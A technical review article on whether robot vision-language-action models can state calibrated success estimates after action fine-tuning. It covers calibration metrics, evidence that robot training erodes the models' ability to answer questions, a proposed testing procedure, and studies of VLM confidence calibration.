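# Can a robot model say how likely it is to succeed? Stated success estimates after action fine-tuning

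## What it means for a robot model to state its chance of success

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that controls a robot. It takes in camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, such as "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket", and outputs movements for the robot's arm. Engineers usually build a VLA from a vision-language model (VLM), a network that takes in images and text and answers in text. The resulting robot controller, or policy, succeeds on some attempts and fails on others, so anyone about to let it handle something fragile would want to know its chance of success. Since the network began as a question-answering system, an obvious approach is to ask it. Whether its answer is usable depends first on how the robot training changed the network.

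### From answering questions to moving an arm

*OpenVLA* (2024), which introduced an open-source VLA of the same name, describes a typical VLM as three connected parts. A visual encoder turns an image into a list of vectors, a small projector converts those vectors into a language model's input format, and the language model processes them along with the text. The language model's output layer, the language head, assigns a probability to every word fragment, or token, in a fixed vocabulary. The model trains by repeatedly predicting the next token of text on material from the internet.

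Google's RT-2, announced in July 2023, showed that the same machinery could output movements. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* describes an experiment in which researchers put a can of Coca-Cola on a counter beside framed photographs of celebrities and told the robot to "move coke can to Taylor Swift". The robot did it, although Swift appeared nowhere in its robot data. The model learned to link her name to her face from the internet material, and the robot training linked this knowledge to a motion.

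That robot training uses demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot carrying out a task, with the camera images, the instruction and the movement at each moment. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, write the usual training objective as

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_t, \ell)\right]$$

where $o_t$ is the robot's observation at time $t$, $\ell$ is the instruction, $a_{t:t+H}$ is the next stretch of movement in the demonstration and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. In plain terms, the network should give high probability to whatever the demonstrator did next. Success and failure appear nowhere in the formula.

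OpenVLA represents robot movements as tokens in a language model's vocabulary. Each control step consists of seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing it. For each number, OpenVLA divides the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data into 256 equal bins, so a movement becomes a string of seven bin numbers. The language model's tokenizer has room for only 100 new tokens, so OpenVLA replaces the 256 least-used tokens in the vocabulary with action tokens. It then trains the network with 27 passes over 970,000 demonstrations and computes the loss only on the action tokens. The network keeps its language head, but the loss does not reward it for producing sentences, and the ability to answer questions tends to decay under such training.

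Other models pack the movements more tightly. *SCALE* (2026) describes the FAST tokenizer, which converts a stretch of movement into frequency components, merges common patterns and writes the result as a variable number of tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. (Some authors use "action token" far more loosely. Zhong, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models*, count plans, code and goal images under the term. For reading probabilities, only the narrow sense of a vocabulary entry matters.)

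Another design generates movements without using the language head. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) adds a second, smaller set of weights, the action expert, to a VLM of 3 billion parameters. The action expert has 300 million parameters and uses flow matching, a relative of the diffusion method behind image generators. It starts from random noise with the same dimensions as a plan for the next 50 movements and turns the noise into that plan in ten small steps, computing at each step which direction to shift it.

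Physical Intelligence's later models combine the two designs. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA with a VLM backbone of 4 billion parameters and an action expert of 860 million. The backbone learns to predict FAST tokens and receives no gradients from the action expert, but the action expert generates the movements that the robot executes.

*Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) replaces OpenVLA's output layer with a small network that converts the final internal state into continuous movement values, trained to minimise the average absolute error. Without the original output layer, the model can no longer answer in words. Together with faster decoding and longer action sequences, the change raised OpenVLA's average success rate on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks, from 76.5% to 97.1%.

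### The probability that an estimate aims at

Let $Y = 1$ if an attempt ends in success and $Y = 0$ if it ends in failure. A success estimate aims at

$$p_t = P(Y = 1 \mid \ell, o_{\le t})$$

which is the probability that this policy's attempt will succeed, given the instruction and everything the robot has observed up to time $t$. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, work with nearly the same quantity, except that they also condition on the action that the policy has just chosen.

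The estimate has to be specific to "this policy". A tin lying on its side may be easy for a person and most robots to lift, but a policy may fail to lift it if its demonstrations never included a tin in that position. How hard a task looks is therefore a different quantity from the policy's chance of success, even if the two are often correlated.

The probability also changes during an attempt. Before the robot moves, the only observations are the instruction and the first camera images. Zollo and Zemel concentrate on this moment because a warning is most useful when nothing has gone wrong yet and a person can still take over. As the attempt proceeds, new evidence should change the estimate. It should fall if the gripper closes on air, and it should be near zero once the glass lies broken on the floor, whatever it was at the start. An estimate at this stage can trigger a stop. After the attempt,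 $Y$ has its value, and the model only has to recognise the outcome (is the soup in the basket?). Any remaining uncertainty is about what the camera shows. The answer can still prompt a second try or serve as a label for later training. A model may recognise failures well but forecast them badly, so a good score on finished attempts is weak evidence about estimates made beforehand.

### Three ways to read an estimate

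The most literal method is to show the model the scene, give it the instruction, and ask how likely the robot is to complete the task on a scale from 0 to 100%. The reply, perhaps "70%", is a stated estimate, which the literature also calls verbalized confidence. This estimate is different from the probability that the language head assigns to the text of the reply. For example, a model can assign a probability of 0.95 to writing "70%".

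Alternatively, one asks a yes-or-no question ("Will the robot succeed?") and ignores the text of the reply. The estimate comes from the probabilities that the language head gives to the two possible answers:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

Like a stated estimate, this answer-token probability requires a language head that still responds sensibly to questions, but it doesn't depend on how well the model handles percentages.

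The remaining option uses no words. In a VLA with action tokens, every movement comes with probabilities of its own, and Zollo and Zemel turn these into a score. For each of the $D$ dimensions of the movement they take the probability of the token that the policy selected, and they average:

$$c_t = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} \max_k \, p_{t,k}^{(d)}$$

For OpenVLA, $D$ is 7 and $k$ runs over the 256 bins. The average is a heuristic. If each of the seven tokens has a probability of 0.9, the average is 0.9 and the probability of the whole movement, the product of the seven probabilities, is about 0.48, but neither is the probability of completing the task. The average may still be related to success because a policy tends to give high probability to its actions in situations that resemble its training data, where it also tends to succeed. Zollo and Zemel call the score a proxy and test it against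 outcomes. They also note that it is inherently limited because the policy may still assign high probability to its next movement after an irreversible failure.

Other designs lack even this signal. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) note in *π\*0.6* that flow-matching models do not readily yield a tractable likelihood for their actions. The regression head that Kim and colleagues fitted to OpenVLA outputs a single value per dimension, with no distribution around it.

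A probe is a small classifier trained on recorded attempts with known outcomes to recognize which of the policy's internal states go with failure. It can work with any of these architectures, since all of them have internal states, but someone has to collect the outcomes first. Amin and colleagues also use outcomes, but they train a separate network, with its own smaller VLM backbone, to predict how many steps remain until success, on a scale from −1 to 0 where 0 means completion. The output drops visibly when the robot makes a mistake. It is still not a probability of success, because it combines time and risk in one number, so a slow but safe attempt can get the same value as a quick but doubtful one.

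### Scoring the estimates

Suppose that a policy has made $N$ attempts, and that attempt $i$ has an estimate $c_i$ and an outcome $y_i$. Calibration means that the estimates agree with the observed success rates:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid C = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c$$

Among all the attempts with an estimate of 80%, then, 80% should succeed.

Real data never satisfy this exactly, and expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap. One sorts the attempts by their estimates, divides them into $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$, and compares each bin's success rate, $\text{acc}(B_m)$, with its average estimate, $\text{conf}(B_m)$:

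$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \, \bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

An ECE of 0.1 means that the estimates are off by ten percentage points on average. Zollo and Zemel also report a version that squares the gaps, which gives large errors more weight. ECE is noisy in small samples. Zollo and Zemel use 500 attempts and 12 bins for each set of tasks, or about 42 attempts per bin. If the true success rate in a bin is 60%, luck alone will typically move the observed rate by seven or eight points.

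The Brier score is the mean squared difference between estimate and outcome:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better, and a forecaster gets the lowest expected score by giving the true probability. If the true chance is $p$ and the estimate is $c$, the expected score is $(c - p)^2 + p(1 - p)$. The second term does not depend on the estimate, and the first is zero only when $c = p$.

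Discrimination, the ability to rank successes above failures, has its own measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). With $n_1$ successes and $n_0$ failures,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0} \sum_{i:\, y_i = 1} \; \sum_{j:\, y_j = 0} \left( \mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j] \right)$$

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Only the order of the estimates matters, so halving every estimate leaves AUROC unchanged.

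The measures can differ, as in a made-up case where a policy succeeds on 300 of 500 attempts. Half of the attempts are easy, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with a 30% success rate.

| Estimate given | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for every attempt | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 for easy attempts, 0.3 for hard ones | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 for easy attempts, 0.80 for hard ones | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.81 |

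The constant guess is perfectly calibrated, since the policy does succeed 60% of the time, but it gives an operator no reason to stop one attempt and allow another. Because a model could reach an ECE of zero by always stating the same number, Zollo and Zemel, in an appendix, compare their results with a predictor that always gives the mean confidence. The overconfident estimates in the last row separate easy attempts from hard ones as well as the honest estimates do, and an operator who knew about the bias could correct for it with a few recorded outcomes. However, anyone who took the 0.80 at face value would see more failures than expected, and these estimates have a worse Brier score than the constant guess.

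AUROC can also be misleadingly high. If an evaluation pools ten tasks of very different difficulty, an estimate that only reflects how hard each task is will get a good score, even if it does not separate likely failures from likely successes within any single task.

### The case against asking in words

Zollo and Zemel measure confidence without asking the model to put it into words, and they give their reasons in an appendix on related work. Researchers on large language models (LLMs) have asked models about their confidence in multiple-choice form, had them write it out, and sampled many answers to the same question to see whether they agree. Zollo and Zemel consider these methods hard to apply to robots. An LLM can finish its answer before anyone measures confidence, but a robot's failures need to be flagged early enough to prevent accidents. Running many full attempts in the physical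 world to compare them may be impossible. They also write that current VLAs "lack the flexible and robust text-to-text interface of LLMs", so these models can't be expected to answer questions about their confidence in an action.

Only the last of these reasons counts against a stated estimate. The need for early warning rules out methods that wait for the attempt to finish, but a person can ask for an estimate before the robot first moves, which is when Zollo and Zemel mostly read their own signal. The burden of repeated attempts rules out comparing many samples, but a person needs to ask only once. The remaining reason is the text interface, on which the appendix makes an observation about existing models but reports no experiment.

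How well the observation holds depends on the model. It is true by construction for the version of OpenVLA whose output layer Kim and colleagues replaced, but it needs qualifying for π0.5. The network that Black and colleagues describe produces text as well as movement. It writes out the next subtask, such as "pick up the plate", before the action expert generates the motion, and its training data include questions and answers about images from the web. Such a model could at least use its text output to state an estimate.

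Being able to output text does not mean that a robot model has a useful success estimate to give. The text tasks that Black and colleagues list for π0.5 are captioning, question answering, locating objects and predicting subtasks, none of which involves estimating the robot's own chance of success. Failures are also often scarce in robot data. Kim and colleagues, for instance, filtered out unsuccessful demonstrations before fine-tuning on LIBERO. π0.7 does train on failures, and human annotators score each episode's quality from 1 to 5 and mark the segments with mistakes. However, those labels are part of the prompt. The network learns to move in the way the label describes, and at run time the operator asks for high quality and no mistakes, so the training described in the paper does not require the model to predict the label for its own attempt.

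One can instead ask the VLM that the policy was fine-tuned from, whose language ability is intact. But that VLM has no record of the policy's attempts, so unless someone supplies one, it can base its estimate only on how the scene and the task look.

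## Checking whether an action-trained model can still answer a question

Zollo and Zemel set stated estimates aside partly because current VLAs lack a robust text interface, but they reported no test of that claim. One simple test is to ask a VLA and its original backbone the same questions about the same images and compare their scores. Two groups published such comparisons in 2026, and both found that robot training had destroyed most of the backbone's ability to answer.

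### Scores before and after robot training

In *TwinBrainVLA*, Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two of Alibaba's VLMs, Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, on robot demonstrations alone and tested them during training on four benchmarks of visual understanding. One of these, POPE, consists of yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in an image. Qwen3-VL scored 88.87% on POPE before the robot training and 0.04% after it. Adding ordinary image questions to the robot data did not prevent the collapse. It is hard to say which kinds of VLA this result represents, because the models were the group's own fine-tunes rather than robot policies in use, and the paper does not specify the action head or robot dataset for this experiment.

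The 0.04% figure is strange, because random guessing would get about half of yes-or-no questions right. If the figure is accuracy, a model that always answered "yes" or "no" would have to recognise the right answer and then give the opposite to score so low. It is much more likely that the model had stopped giving either answer. However, Yu and colleagues only write "score", and researchers often report POPE results as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall on the "yes" answers. A model that replied "no" to everything would get an F1 score of zero. In either case, a result this low is weak evidence about what the model can see in the image.

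*Bring Back Language to Actions* (Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues, 2026) compares PaliGemma, a Google VLM with 3 billion parameters, with two VLAs that Physical Intelligence built from it: π0-FAST, which outputs movements as tokens, and π0.5, which generates them by flow matching. It tests the models on answering questions about photographs (the VQAv2 benchmark), captioning photographs, and answering questions about scenes in which a robot works. The last row of the table gives the success rate on simulated LIBERO tasks, averaged over three task sets.

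| Test | PaliGemma | π0-FAST | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about photographs (VQAv2) | 53.8 | 9.9 | 8.2 |
| Captions: overlap in wording (ROUGE-L) | 33.6 | 1.2 | 9.4 |
| Captions: similarity in meaning (BERTScore) | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.5 |
| Robot scenes: state of an object | 44.4 | 15.5 | 8.8 |
| Robot scenes: spatial relations | 21.7 | 5.7 | 0 |
| Robot scenes: attributes | 32.4 | 3.8 | 0 |
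| LIBERO tasks completed | 0 | 80.0 | 91.3 |

When asked to describe a scene, π0.5 produced "Wood Wood Wood", "Robot Bot Bot", the single word "Colored", or strings of symbols. For one kitchen image it produced "Kitchen pan", which is relevant to the scene but doesn't describe it. BERTScore, which compares texts by the similarity of their vector representations, still gave π0-FAST 68.2 even though the wording of its captions had almost nothing in common with the references. Someone who looked only at BERTScore could conclude that the model had become just a bit less fluent.

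The result for π0.5 is more surprising than the one for π0-FAST, because π0.5, which Aissi and colleagues describe as co-trained, learned from questions about web images as well as from robot data. However, they do not name the exact checkpoints (saved versions of the weights) they used. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *From Intention to Execution* that practical use of a VLA requires fine-tuning on demonstrations from the target domain, so a π0.5 model that completes over 90% of LIBERO tasks has probably had extra training on LIBERO. That training could have removed an earlier checkpoint's ability to answer questions. The low scores are therefore good evidence about the weights that Aissi and colleagues ran, but weaker evidence about other π0.5 checkpoints.

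### Why the ability to answer decays

In a VLA that outputs action tokens, the training loss itself works against words. Suppose that the demonstration calls for action token $k^*$. The loss is $L = -\log p_{k^*}$, and its gradient with respect to the score $z_k$ that the language head gives to any token $k$, before it turns the scores into probabilities, is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbf{1}[k = k^*]$$

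The word "Yes" is never the target, so the gradient for its score is $p_{\text{Yes}}$, which is positive. Gradient descent moves each score against its gradient, so every training step pushes the score of "Yes" down as long as "Yes" has any appreciable probability. The same happens to "No" and every other word.

In principle, the network could learn to suppress words only when the prompt calls for a movement, and still answer questions as before. But if the training data contain no ordinary questions, training does not penalize a network that responds to every prompt with action tokens.

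Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, found traces of this training throughout the weights. Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward block, whose output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors. Passing one of these vectors through the language head shows which tokens it makes more likely. In both OpenVLA and π0, action tokens made up at least a few percent of the vectors' top 100 tokens in every layer, and their share was largest in the final layer.

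A VLA with a separate action expert can lose its language by a different route. Here the loss may not involve the language head at all, but it still changes the backbone, because the gradients pass through the action expert to reach it:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_{\text{backbone}}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h} \, \frac{\partial h}{\partial \theta_{\text{backbone}}}$$

where $h$ stands for the internal states that the backbone passes to the expert. The first factor depends on the expert's weights, which are random when training begins. The earliest updates therefore adjust the backbone to suit an untrained network, and they can damage features on which the language head relies. Even if the head itself stays the same, it then receives internal states that it can no longer turn into sensible text. The design of π0.7, in which no gradients flow from the expert to the backbone, rules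 this out. None of the before-and-after comparisons isolates the effect, though, and it can't be the whole explanation, because π0-FAST has no separate expert and scored about as badly as π0.5 on photographs.

The robot data are also narrow. Fang and colleagues point out that recent robotics datasets mostly use short commands of the form "put X on Y". Training on such data does nothing to preserve what the network learned from the internet about road signs or famous faces, and any update that helps with movement can overwrite it. Yu and colleagues attribute the loss to this mismatch between robot data and VLM training data. In *Don't Blind Your VLA*, Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025) hypothesize more specifically that a VLA loses knowledge in the domains absent from its robot data.

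The weights also change substantially. Aissi and colleagues compared PaliGemma with each of its two VLAs across 602 weight matrices, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two matrices point in the same direction. The similarity was about 0.80 to 0.85 in the earliest layers and 0.65 to 0.70 in the deepest. The larger change in deeper layers fits with Häon and colleagues' finding that action tokens are most common in the final layer. It also raises the possibility that much of the damage is close to the output, and that earlier layers still contain information the model cannot express.

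### Losing words and losing knowledge

A VLA that outputs "Wood Wood Wood" might have kept the backbone's knowledge and lost only the ability to put it into words, or it might have lost both. The difference matters for success estimates. If it has lost only that ability, someone might restore it or read the estimate from inside the network, but lost knowledge has to come from new training or from another model.

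Häon and colleagues provide some evidence that much of what a model learned before robot training survives inside it. They drew ten feed-forward vectors at random from each layer of PaliGemma and of π0, and checked whether at least four of the top 30 tokens for each vector shared a recognisable pattern. The two models had such patterns at similar rates, and many of the patterns related to meaning. Häon and colleagues estimate that robot training rewired less than 25% of the feed-forward neurons for predicting actions. They used π0 rather than OpenVLA for this comparison because PaliGemma's larger vocabulary makes single tokens easier to interpret. In OpenVLA, they strengthened groups of neurons whose tokens related to "fast" or to "slow" while the model controlled a simulated arm, and the gripper moved on average 27.73% farther with the "fast" groups. So at least some word meanings in OpenVLA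 still affect its behaviour, although its final output consists only of action tokens.

Häon and colleagues' finding does not show that the knowledge is intact. A vector that favours a group of related words shows that the vocabulary is still organised by meaning, but the model may no longer activate that vector when it sees the relevant object. Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues examined activations by asking models whether they saw a cup, a bottle or a knife in photographs, then plotting the internal representation of the object's name in two dimensions. The three objects formed separate clusters in Prismatic, the VLM from which OpenVLA was built, but overlapped heavily in OpenVLA. Two-dimensional plots of this kind can distort distances, so I would not rely on the plot alone. It is compatible with Häon and colleagues' finding, though, because a model's fixed weights can stay organised by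 meaning even if its responses to particular images no longer are.

A more direct approach is to ask the question in words and let the robot answer by moving. Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues built VL-Think, a set of simulated tasks that does this. A robot arm has to pick up a carrot, placed so that the grasp always works, and put it on the board that matches the instruction, such as "the yield sign" or "the odd number". Since the movement is always about the same, the result depends mainly on whether the model connects the words with the right picture. The researchers also showed the VLM the first image of the same scene and asked whether it saw the matching board and whether that board was on the left, in the centre or on the right.

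*Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea in a larger test, Act2Answer, which turns 1,720 questions from existing VLM benchmarks into choices between two pictures. The robot answers by placing a cube on one of them. Each question appears twice, with the pictures swapped, so a robot that always chooses the left picture gets 50%. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for OpenVLA and Prismatic on both tests.

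| Subject | VL-Think: Prismatic | VL-Think: OpenVLA | Act2Answer: Prismatic | Act2Answer: OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 69 | 69 | 96 | 89 |
| Shape | 59 | 40 | 85 | 64 |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 29 | 76 | 46 |
| Public-information signs | 62 | 24 | 75 | 49 |
| Weather symbols | 62 | 32 | – | – |
| Odd and even numbers | 45 | 43 | – | – |
| Clock times | – | – | 96 | 49 |
| Celebrities | – | – | 99 | 50 |
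| Counting | – | – | 52 | 48 |

OpenVLA places the cube correctly in 89% of the colour episodes, so poor motor skill cannot explain why it performs at chance when the pictures show clocks. It has either lost its knowledge of clocks or can no longer use that knowledge to control the arm. The pattern also fits the hypothesis about absent domains, because robot instructions often mention colours and rarely mention the time of day. However, Act2Answer and VL-Think are not independent tests, because Act2Answer takes its colour, traffic and public-information items from VL-Think. In both tests, the VLM answers in words while the VLA acts, so the size of the gap between them partly reflects the difference between the two tasks.

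PaliGemma's results in Act2Answer show how misleading that difference can be. It scored between 47% and 53% in all twelve categories, including 47% on colour, while π0, which Physical Intelligence built from it, reached 86% on colour by acting. Robot training may have taught π0 some of this, but PaliGemma answers more than half of the VQAv2 questions correctly, so it must have some ability to recognise colour. It probably failed because of the form of the question. Its scores therefore don't measure how much π0 lost, and they show that even a model that has never trained on robot data can fail to answer questions about things it knows.

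To find out whether the information was still inside the VLAs, Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each layer's internal states to pick out the correct picture in categories such as emotion, object state and counting, where OpenVLA's actions were at chance. The best backbone layer averaged 68.7% accuracy in OpenVLA and 65.0% in π0. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers and declined towards the output. In π0's action expert, the best layer reached only 55.4%. These numbers make the models look somewhat better than they are, since they come from the best of many layers, and a classifier trained on the right answers can pick up features that the policy never uses. Still, they suggest that the middle layers hold part of the answer, which fades before it can guide a movement.

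A robot's actions are also an imperfect measure of what its model knows. Fang and colleagues tracked whether the gripper came close to the correct object, separately from whether the robot completed the task. A π0 model fine-tuned on the common robot dataset BridgeV2 reached for the right object in 84.5% of cases but finished only 30.4% of the tasks, so it would seem to understand far less than it does if judged by completed tasks alone. Language still caused some errors. When the instructions also told the robot what not to touch, the share of attempts in which it approached the right object fell from 95.9% to 71.9%.

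### A procedure for checking a particular model

Because the losses differ so much between models and subjects, anyone who wants a stated estimate from a VLA has to test that particular VLA. The test should use the exact weights that will control the robot, after the last round of fine-tuning. When Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA further on a small pick-and-place dataset, its score on colour fell from 89% to 82%. Besides the question about success, the test should include questions with known answers, preferably about images from the robot's own cameras ("Is there a bowl on the table?").

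The first thing to measure is the share of readable replies. The model generates its reply freely, and the reply counts as readable if it meets a rule fixed in advance, such as beginning with "yes" or "no" or containing one number between 0 and 100. Reporting accuracy both over all questions and over the readable replies only is useful. A model might give readable replies to 2% of the questions and get 90% of those right. Its overall accuracy would be 1.8%, which makes it look as if it knows nothing, but the few readable replies suggest that its main problem is producing a readable answer. Another model might give readable replies 98% of the time but get only half of them right, which means it can produce readable answers but is guessing.

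Answer-token probabilities need a different check, because they always produce a number. Let $A$ be the set of allowed answers, with variants such as "yes" and "YES" included. The total probability on the allowed answers is

$$M = \sum_{a \in A} P(a \mid \text{image}, \text{question})$$

Suppose that a VLA, asked whether the robot will succeed, gives $P(\text{Yes}) = 0.0004$ and $P(\text{No}) = 0.0001$. The usual formula turns these into an estimate of

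$$\hat{p} = \frac{0.0004}{0.0004 + 0.0001} = 0.80$$

An operator would see "80%", but $M$, the total probability on Yes and No, is only 0.0005. The remaining 99.95% lies on other tokens, so the model was about to output something else. A model that can still answer the question, with $P(\text{Yes}) = 0.76$ and $P(\text{No}) = 0.19$, would also give 80%, but with $M = 0.95$. Dividing by $M$ removes the only sign that anything is wrong, as does restricting the output to the allowed answers, which many evaluation programs do.

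If $M$ is low, the next step is to check which tokens hold the rest of the probability. If they are action tokens, the model is treating the question as a request to move. If they are words such as "The", the model may be starting a full sentence, and a prompt that demands a one-word answer could fix the problem. The ratio between "Yes" and "No" may still be useful when $M$ is low, because the training loss pushes both words down without ever rewarding one over the other, so some of the backbone's preference between them could survive at tiny probabilities. Only a comparison with recorded outcomes can establish whether it does, and until someone has made that comparison, the 80% should not be read as a chance of success.

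An answer can also be readable and have nearly all the probability, yet be unrelated to the scene. Changing the input can reveal this. Replacing the camera image with a blank one or one from another task should change the answers to questions about objects. Naming an object that is not on the table should lower the estimate of success. Reversing the question is another test. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8 for "Will the robot succeed?", it should give "Yes" about 0.2 for "Will the robot fail?". A model that gives 0.8 to both tends to agree regardless of the question.

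In Act2Answer, a VLA called SpatialVLA scored 90% on symmetry questions with the pictures in one arrangement and 0% with them mirrored. These scores show that the model almost always chose the same side, but their average, 45%, looks like ordinary guessing.

The last step is to put the same questions to the backbone, with the same images and, as far as the models' input formats allow, the same wording. Wording can matter as much as robot training. When Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues replaced the question "Do you see...?" with an instruction to put a cube on the object, the VLM Qwen3-8B's score on emotions fell from 86% to 55%, though its weights were unchanged. If the backbone also fails a question, as Prismatic did on counting, the VLA's failure is not evidence of forgetting. If only the VLA fails, the earlier checks help to tell whether the problem is words or knowledge. Small differences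 in score mean little, because a model that guesses on 300 yes-or-no questions will score within about 5.7 points of 50% in 95% of cases.

A VLA that passes all of these checks can answer questions about what is in front of the robot. Judging whether its success estimates are accurate also requires the outcomes of real attempts.

### The missing comparison

None of the studies above asked a model to estimate its chance of success. Yu and colleagues used general benchmarks, Aissi and colleagues used captions and questions about scenes, and the two tests that inferred knowledge from actions covered subjects such as signs, shapes and faces. There may be no published study that measures one model's stated success estimates before and after action fine-tuning.

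Such a study would not be very hard to run. The researchers would record a few hundred attempts by a VLA, keeping the first camera image, the instruction and the outcome of each. They would then ask the VLA and its backbone the same question about every attempt and compare both sets of answers with the outcomes, using AUROC to measure how well the answers rank the attempts and the Brier score to measure how accurate the numbers are. They would also have to report the share of readable answers and the total probability $M$, since otherwise readers could not tell a VLA that had lost the ability to answer in words from one that judged its chances poorly. Each task would need to be scored separately.

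General language scores are a poor guide to whether robot training has destroyed a useful estimate of success. The version of π0.5 that Aissi and colleagues tested scored 8.2 on photographs, down from 53.8, so it would probably give mostly unreadable answers about success as well. But the backbone may never have predicted a robot's success well, in which case the training had little to destroy. Similarly, in VL-Think, OpenVLA lost almost nothing on odd and even numbers, where its backbone, Prismatic, had scored only 45%.

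## Asking the original vision-language model before the attempt

A VLM that has never gone through robot training can still answer questions in words, so an operator can ask it for the success estimate that the VLA can no longer state. The answer's usefulness depends on how well VLMs judge probabilities in general and on what a VLM can infer about a policy it has never observed.

### Putting the question

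The VLM should receive the same first camera image and instruction as the policy. The prompt should also describe the robot and its controller, since otherwise the VLM's estimate could be for a person doing the task instead of a research robot. For example, the prompt could be: "The image shows the workspace of a robot arm with a two-finger gripper. A neural network that learned from human demonstrations controls the arm. Its instruction is 'pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket'. The attempt succeeds if the soup is in the basket within 60 seconds. How likely is success, from 0 to 100%?"

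The right answer depends on how success is defined, but the sentence that defines it is easy to leave out. For example, if a policy drops the tin twice and places it on the third try, the time limit determines whether it succeeded.

For a yes-or-no answer, the last line becomes "Will the attempt succeed? Answer Yes or No", and the answer-token probability serves as the estimate. A request for a number can also yield more than the printed reply. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, ask VLMs for a confidence from 0 to 10 and weight each number by the probability $P(C = c)$ that the language head gives it:

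$$\mu = \sum_{c=0}^{10} \frac{c}{10}\, P(C = c)$$

If the model gives 7 a probability of 0.5, 8 a probability of 0.3 and 9 a probability of 0.2, it will most often print "7", but the weighted average is 7.7, or 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1. The finer scale helps when a model answers "8" to almost everything, because attempts that would otherwise tie can get slightly different scores.

Researchers developed these ways of asking on text. The usual reference for the yes-or-no form is *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022). Its estimate is the probability that the model assigns to a designated "true" token, according to *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026). An early reference for confidence that the model writes out is *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022). *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) relied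 on prompting. One prompt associated with that paper asks for several candidate answers with a confidence for each, and the answer with the highest confidence is kept.

In this line of work, the model judges answers it has produced itself, and the results are already discouraging. Forecasting a robot's attempt is harder, because the backbone has to judge what a different network will do.

### How well VLMs judge their own answers

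Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, asked commercial and open VLMs to reason step by step, answer a question about an image or video, and give a confidence from 0 to 100%. The questions covered university-level image problems (the MMMU-Pro benchmark), lecture-style videos, visual facts and mathematics with diagrams. The table shows accuracy in per cent and ten-bin ECE for six of the models on two of the benchmarks.

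| Model | MMMU-Pro: accuracy | MMMU-Pro: ECE | MathVision: accuracy | MathVision: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.7 | 0.047 | 56.0 | 0.111 |
| o4-mini | 68.7 | 0.174 | 52.4 | 0.327 |
| o1 | 70.4 | 0.245 | 51.0 | 0.447 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0 | 0.321 | 43.0 | 0.535 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 53.8 | 0.392 | 40.8 | 0.580 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 38.7 | 0.496 | 24.9 | 0.660 |

The errors are almost all overconfidence. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so the smaller Qwen model's average stated confidence on MathVision must have been about 91%, though it got only a quarter of the answers right. That model belongs to the same family as one of the backbones that Yu, Lian and colleagues fine-tuned for TwinBrainVLA. OpenAI's o3, the only model that did well, can crop and manipulate images as part of its reasoning. Xuan and colleagues call its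 calibration strong on every task, but that is generous, because its ECE was 0.242 on MathVista, another set of mathematical problems.

Calibration also seems to be worse on images than on text, which matters for a robot because its scene only comes as a picture. The researchers gave models the same problem in both forms, for example as a plotted function and as its formula. Across all domains, Qwen2.5-VL 72B had an ECE of 0.431 on the pictures and 0.200 on the text.

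Better prompting helped a little. When the researchers asked the 72B model to describe the picture and rate its confidence in that description before solving the task, its ECE on the picture problems fell from 0.431 to 0.365. Its stated confidence still differed from its accuracy by more than 36 percentage points on average.

Xiao and colleagues tried training instead. Their method builds on a reward that combines correctness with the Brier score. With $y = 1$ for a right answer, $y = 0$ for a wrong one and $c$ for the stated confidence, the reward is

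$$R = y - (c - y)^2$$

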